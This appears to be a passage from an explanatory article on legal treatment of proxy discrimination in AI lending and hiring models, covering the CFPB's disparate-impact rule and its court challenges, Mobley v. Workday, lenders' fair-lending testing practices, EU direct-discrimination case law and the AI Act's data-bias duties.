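The CFPB bases its argument mainly on the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action. Employment law, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law has no such phrase and only bars discrimination "on the basis of" the listed attributes.

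The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed to the change. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also noted that punitive damages under the credit law depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that intent comes in degrees, so the damages clause still makes sense if every violation is intentional.

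The precedent hardest for the bureau to answer concerns another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. That part bans discrimination "because of" race and other attributes without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau answers that this part also contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment. The exemptions in the credit law, such as permission to ask about marital status for certain purposes, excuse only disparate treatment. This difference is real, but the Court also relied on an earlier decision about similar wording and explained its reasoning only briefly, so it is hard to know how much the exemption mattered.

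The two sides also disagree about what Congress intended. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the new rule objected that the report came two years after Congress wrote the basic ban. That objection is weak for race, which Congress added when it re-enacted the whole law in 1976. The bureau argues more persuasively that a committee report can't create a form of liability that the text of the law leaves out.

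Two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The bureau considers the first two decisions poorly reasoned, and the Supreme Court set aside one of them, a 1987 Fifth Circuit ruling, for other reasons. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for the defendants on another disparate-impact claim, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026). The Chamber had urged the court to hold that the law allows no such claims, but the defendants' win doesn't settle whether it does, since a claim can also fail on its facts.

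Critics argued that disparate-impact claims are especially important for AI models because intent is hard to prove. The bureau replied that deliberate proxies remain illegal and that liability for effects could discourage lenders from using AI to reach more borrowers. It also worried that lenders would take race into account to even out their results, which could violate the Constitution. Critics answered that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that approving one applicant doesn't require rejecting another.

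The bureau's reply about deliberate proxies doesn't address bias that a model unintentionally learns from its labels. Its fallback argument is that if the law doesn't cover such cases, Congress chose to leave them out. That argument depends on whether the bureau has read the law correctly.

Courts are now considering that question. On 27 May 2026, two nonprofit groups and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington, D.C. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to the Act. They also consider the rule invalid because of how the bureau's acting director was appointed, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

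The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have to follow it for now (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Written arguments are scheduled through 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. A second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

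### Mortgages and state law

The new rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage. If a bank used one model, with the same proxy for race, for both car loans and home loans, a car buyer would have to prove intent to discriminate under Regulation B, while a home buyer could base a claim on the model's discriminatory effect. The home buyer would still need more than statistics, because the Supreme Court said in 2015 that a plaintiff must identify the policy that caused the disparity.

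Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many such cases because an April 2025 executive order directed them to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Some states are trying to take over. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that by early September 2026 California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

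New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down. They argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument is close to the CFPB's constitutional concern. It is more convincing when a lender sets different standards by race than when it only drops a feature with little predictive value.

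A few state laws mention proxies or correlations directly, and they differ in what they require:

| Law | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | AI in employment | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes |
| California's civil rights regulations, from October 2025 | Automated decisions in employment | A proxy is a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one, and employers may not use one that discriminates |
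| Colorado's 2021 insurance law | Outside consumer data and models in insurance | Insurers may not use data that correlates with a protected attribute if the harm to a group is out of proportion to the link with insurance risk |

California defines a proxy only by whether it can stand in for a protected trait, so even a harmless feature can be one, but using it is illegal only if it discriminates. Colorado also considers whether the outcome is harmful and whether the use is justified. Illinois bans employers from using ZIP codes "as a proxy" but doesn't explain how to distinguish this from other uses, such as estimating commuting time. Its ban on discriminatory effects is broader, since it can also cover a combination of twenty weak features unrelated to addresses.

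### The case against Workday

The best-known test of these ideas in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit that began in California in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

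Mobley's CV lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. He also alleges that some applications involved personality tests that could reveal a mental health condition. If the software was trained on employers' past choices, it could have learned to penalize applicants based on such clues, much as Amazon's programs did with women's colleges.

In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if it did their screening. But she dismissed the intentional discrimination claim because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

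Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. If employment law required intent, as the new credit rule does, the 2024 dismissal would probably have ended the case before anyone could examine the software.

### How lenders check for proxies

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, mostly out of public view. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews about this testing with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The sample left out smaller lenders and state regulators, and people may describe their employer's practices generously, so the interviews are better evidence of what lenders do than of how often they do it.

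Lenders usually start by sorting models by risk, and they look most closely at those that approve loans or set prices. Staff then review each input variable, first judging whether it has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then testing statistically whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute.

According to a former regulator, lenders often sort variables into three lists. Red variables are barred from models, yellow variables need further analysis, and green variables have a clear and defensible connection to credit. The lists make decisions consistent and easy to explain to an examiner. But a model that uses only green variables could still reveal race through a combination of them.

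For the riskiest models, lenders also compare outcomes between groups. For loans other than mortgages, they usually estimate customers' race from surnames and addresses, using BISG. The law covers several attributes besides race and sex, but an engineer said that lenders mostly tested for those two because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the risk of bias low if the model didn't widen the gap between groups. Defaults are better labels than old approvals because they record what borrowers did rather than what a loan officer thought of them. But this check can't detect bias in the default records. For example, higher past interest rates for one group could have caused some of its defaults.

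If a model shows a disparity, the lender looks for an alternative model that performs about as well but has a smaller disparity. Most of the people interviewed said drop-one testing is the main method. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, checks its accuracy and the disparity, then puts the variable back and repeats this with the next one.

Dropping one variable at a time works when a single variable causes most of the problem. It would achieve almost nothing in the earlier example with twenty features like part-time work, where all twenty together carry 88.3 percent of the penalty on women into the predictions and any nineteen carry 87.8 percent. A lender that tested every feature would find that removing any one made little difference, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that there was nothing to fix. One engineer told Black and colleagues that drop-one is an "old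 school method" that no longer works.

A few lenders go much further and build thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that lose no more than 1 or 2 percent in performance. Others won't accept any loss in performance to reduce disparity. One specialist described modellers who would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another complained that the same firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it.

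Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build the models. One team develops a model and a second team tests it for bias. This separation is meant to avoid disparate treatment, since nobody can build race into a model without data on race. At some lenders, the developers can't see the test results either. An engineer said they "would just be told to change the model" without learning how.

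One lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it. A developer who ran it 150 times could work out which changes affected which group, and would in effect have the demographic data.

The separation rules out reweighing, Pope and Sydnor's method and other remedies that need the protected attribute during training. Many lenders see any use of the attribute during training as a legal risk. Black and colleagues disagree with that view of the law, but a lender that follows it is left to delete variables, which earlier examples showed to be a poor remedy. As a compromise, some lenders use demographic data only to choose among models they have already trained.

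Fair-lending teams can advise, but executives decide whether to accept a costlier model. According to the interviews, they accept one mostly because of the prospect of regular examination by regulators, and less because of the risk of a private lawsuit. A lawyer at one lender admitted that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

The interviews took place before the CFPB finished its rule. One commenter on the rule predicted that it would hardly change banks' compliance programmes, because states and private parties can still sue. If examinations are the main motive, that prediction looks optimistic, at least for loans other than mortgages. Lenders may keep their red lists, which help prevent disparate treatment, but put less effort into finding fairer models.

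### Direct discrimination in the EU

EU law can treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination even if nobody intended harm. The leading case is *Dekker*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 1990. A Dutch training centre considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but refused to hire her because she was pregnant and its insurer would not have covered the cost of her leave.

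The court held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. This was so even though all the candidates were women and the employer had a financial reason for the refusal. Lawyers describe a criterion like pregnancy as "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute.

The classification matters because an employer can defend indirect discrimination, but generally not direct discrimination, by showing that a practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition system makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

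In the Spanish pension case, part-time work was strongly correlated with sex but not inextricably linked to it. Most part-time workers were women, but some were men, so the court treated the scheme as indirect rather than direct discrimination.

An inextricable link also doesn't require a strong correlation. Suppose there are 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 5 of the women are pregnant. Guessing "woman" for the pregnant applicants and "man" for everyone else gives a balanced error rate of 0.475, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Datta and colleagues' two-way measure of association would be only about 0.02. Sharma's test, which looks for the value with the highest share of group members, would flag pregnancy because every pregnant applicant is a woman. An auditor concerned with EU law should therefore check individual values as well as the usual averages.

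Weerts and colleagues apply the legal idea to a model by asking whether it contains a criterion, or a set of criteria, inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, and whether it applies that criterion in a way that treats somebody less favourably. The first question is again about capacity and the second about use, but the standard for capacity is much stricter.

A hiring model that takes points off for past maternity leave would meet both conditions. If the maternity leave column were in the data but did not affect the scores, the model would meet only the first. If the model used career breaks instead, their link to sex would be too loose, and a rejected woman would have to argue indirect discrimination.

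Combinations of features are harder to classify. In Sonna and Grastien's credit example, only men in the data were both single and looking for a car loan. A court would presumably want a link that holds among people in general, not only in one dataset. Weerts and colleagues warn that the EU court has applied the idea intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. Their questions are meant to spot warning signs, so a model that passes may still be unlawful.

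A looser proxy can still lead to direct discrimination if the decision-maker's reason was the protected attribute. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. In other districts they were at about eye level. The EU court said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma.

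That approach suits a neighbourhood variable that somebody chose for a reason, as in redlining, but it is much harder to apply to one that a training program selected. Weerts and colleagues note that judges have no clear test for unconscious human discrimination that they could apply to machines.

### Checking data under the EU's AI Act

Discrimination law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that developers must meet before a system reaches the market. These duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness.

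Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. Doing so could reveal that a label is itself a proxy, such as health costs used in place of illness, which a search for proxies among the features would miss. But the article does not specify a measure of bias or a threshold, so two developers could examine the same data and reach different conclusions.

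Testing for proxies requires data on the protected attribute, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use such data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this category, so developers can use them in tests under the ordinary data protection rules.

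The exception differs from the practice of many American lenders, who keep such data away from the people building the model. It doesn't allow a developer to set different standards for different groups, and discrimination law still applies to the finished system.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A bank that buys its credit model from a software company could then test the model on its own customers, who may differ in neighbourhood, age and origin from the people in the developer's data.
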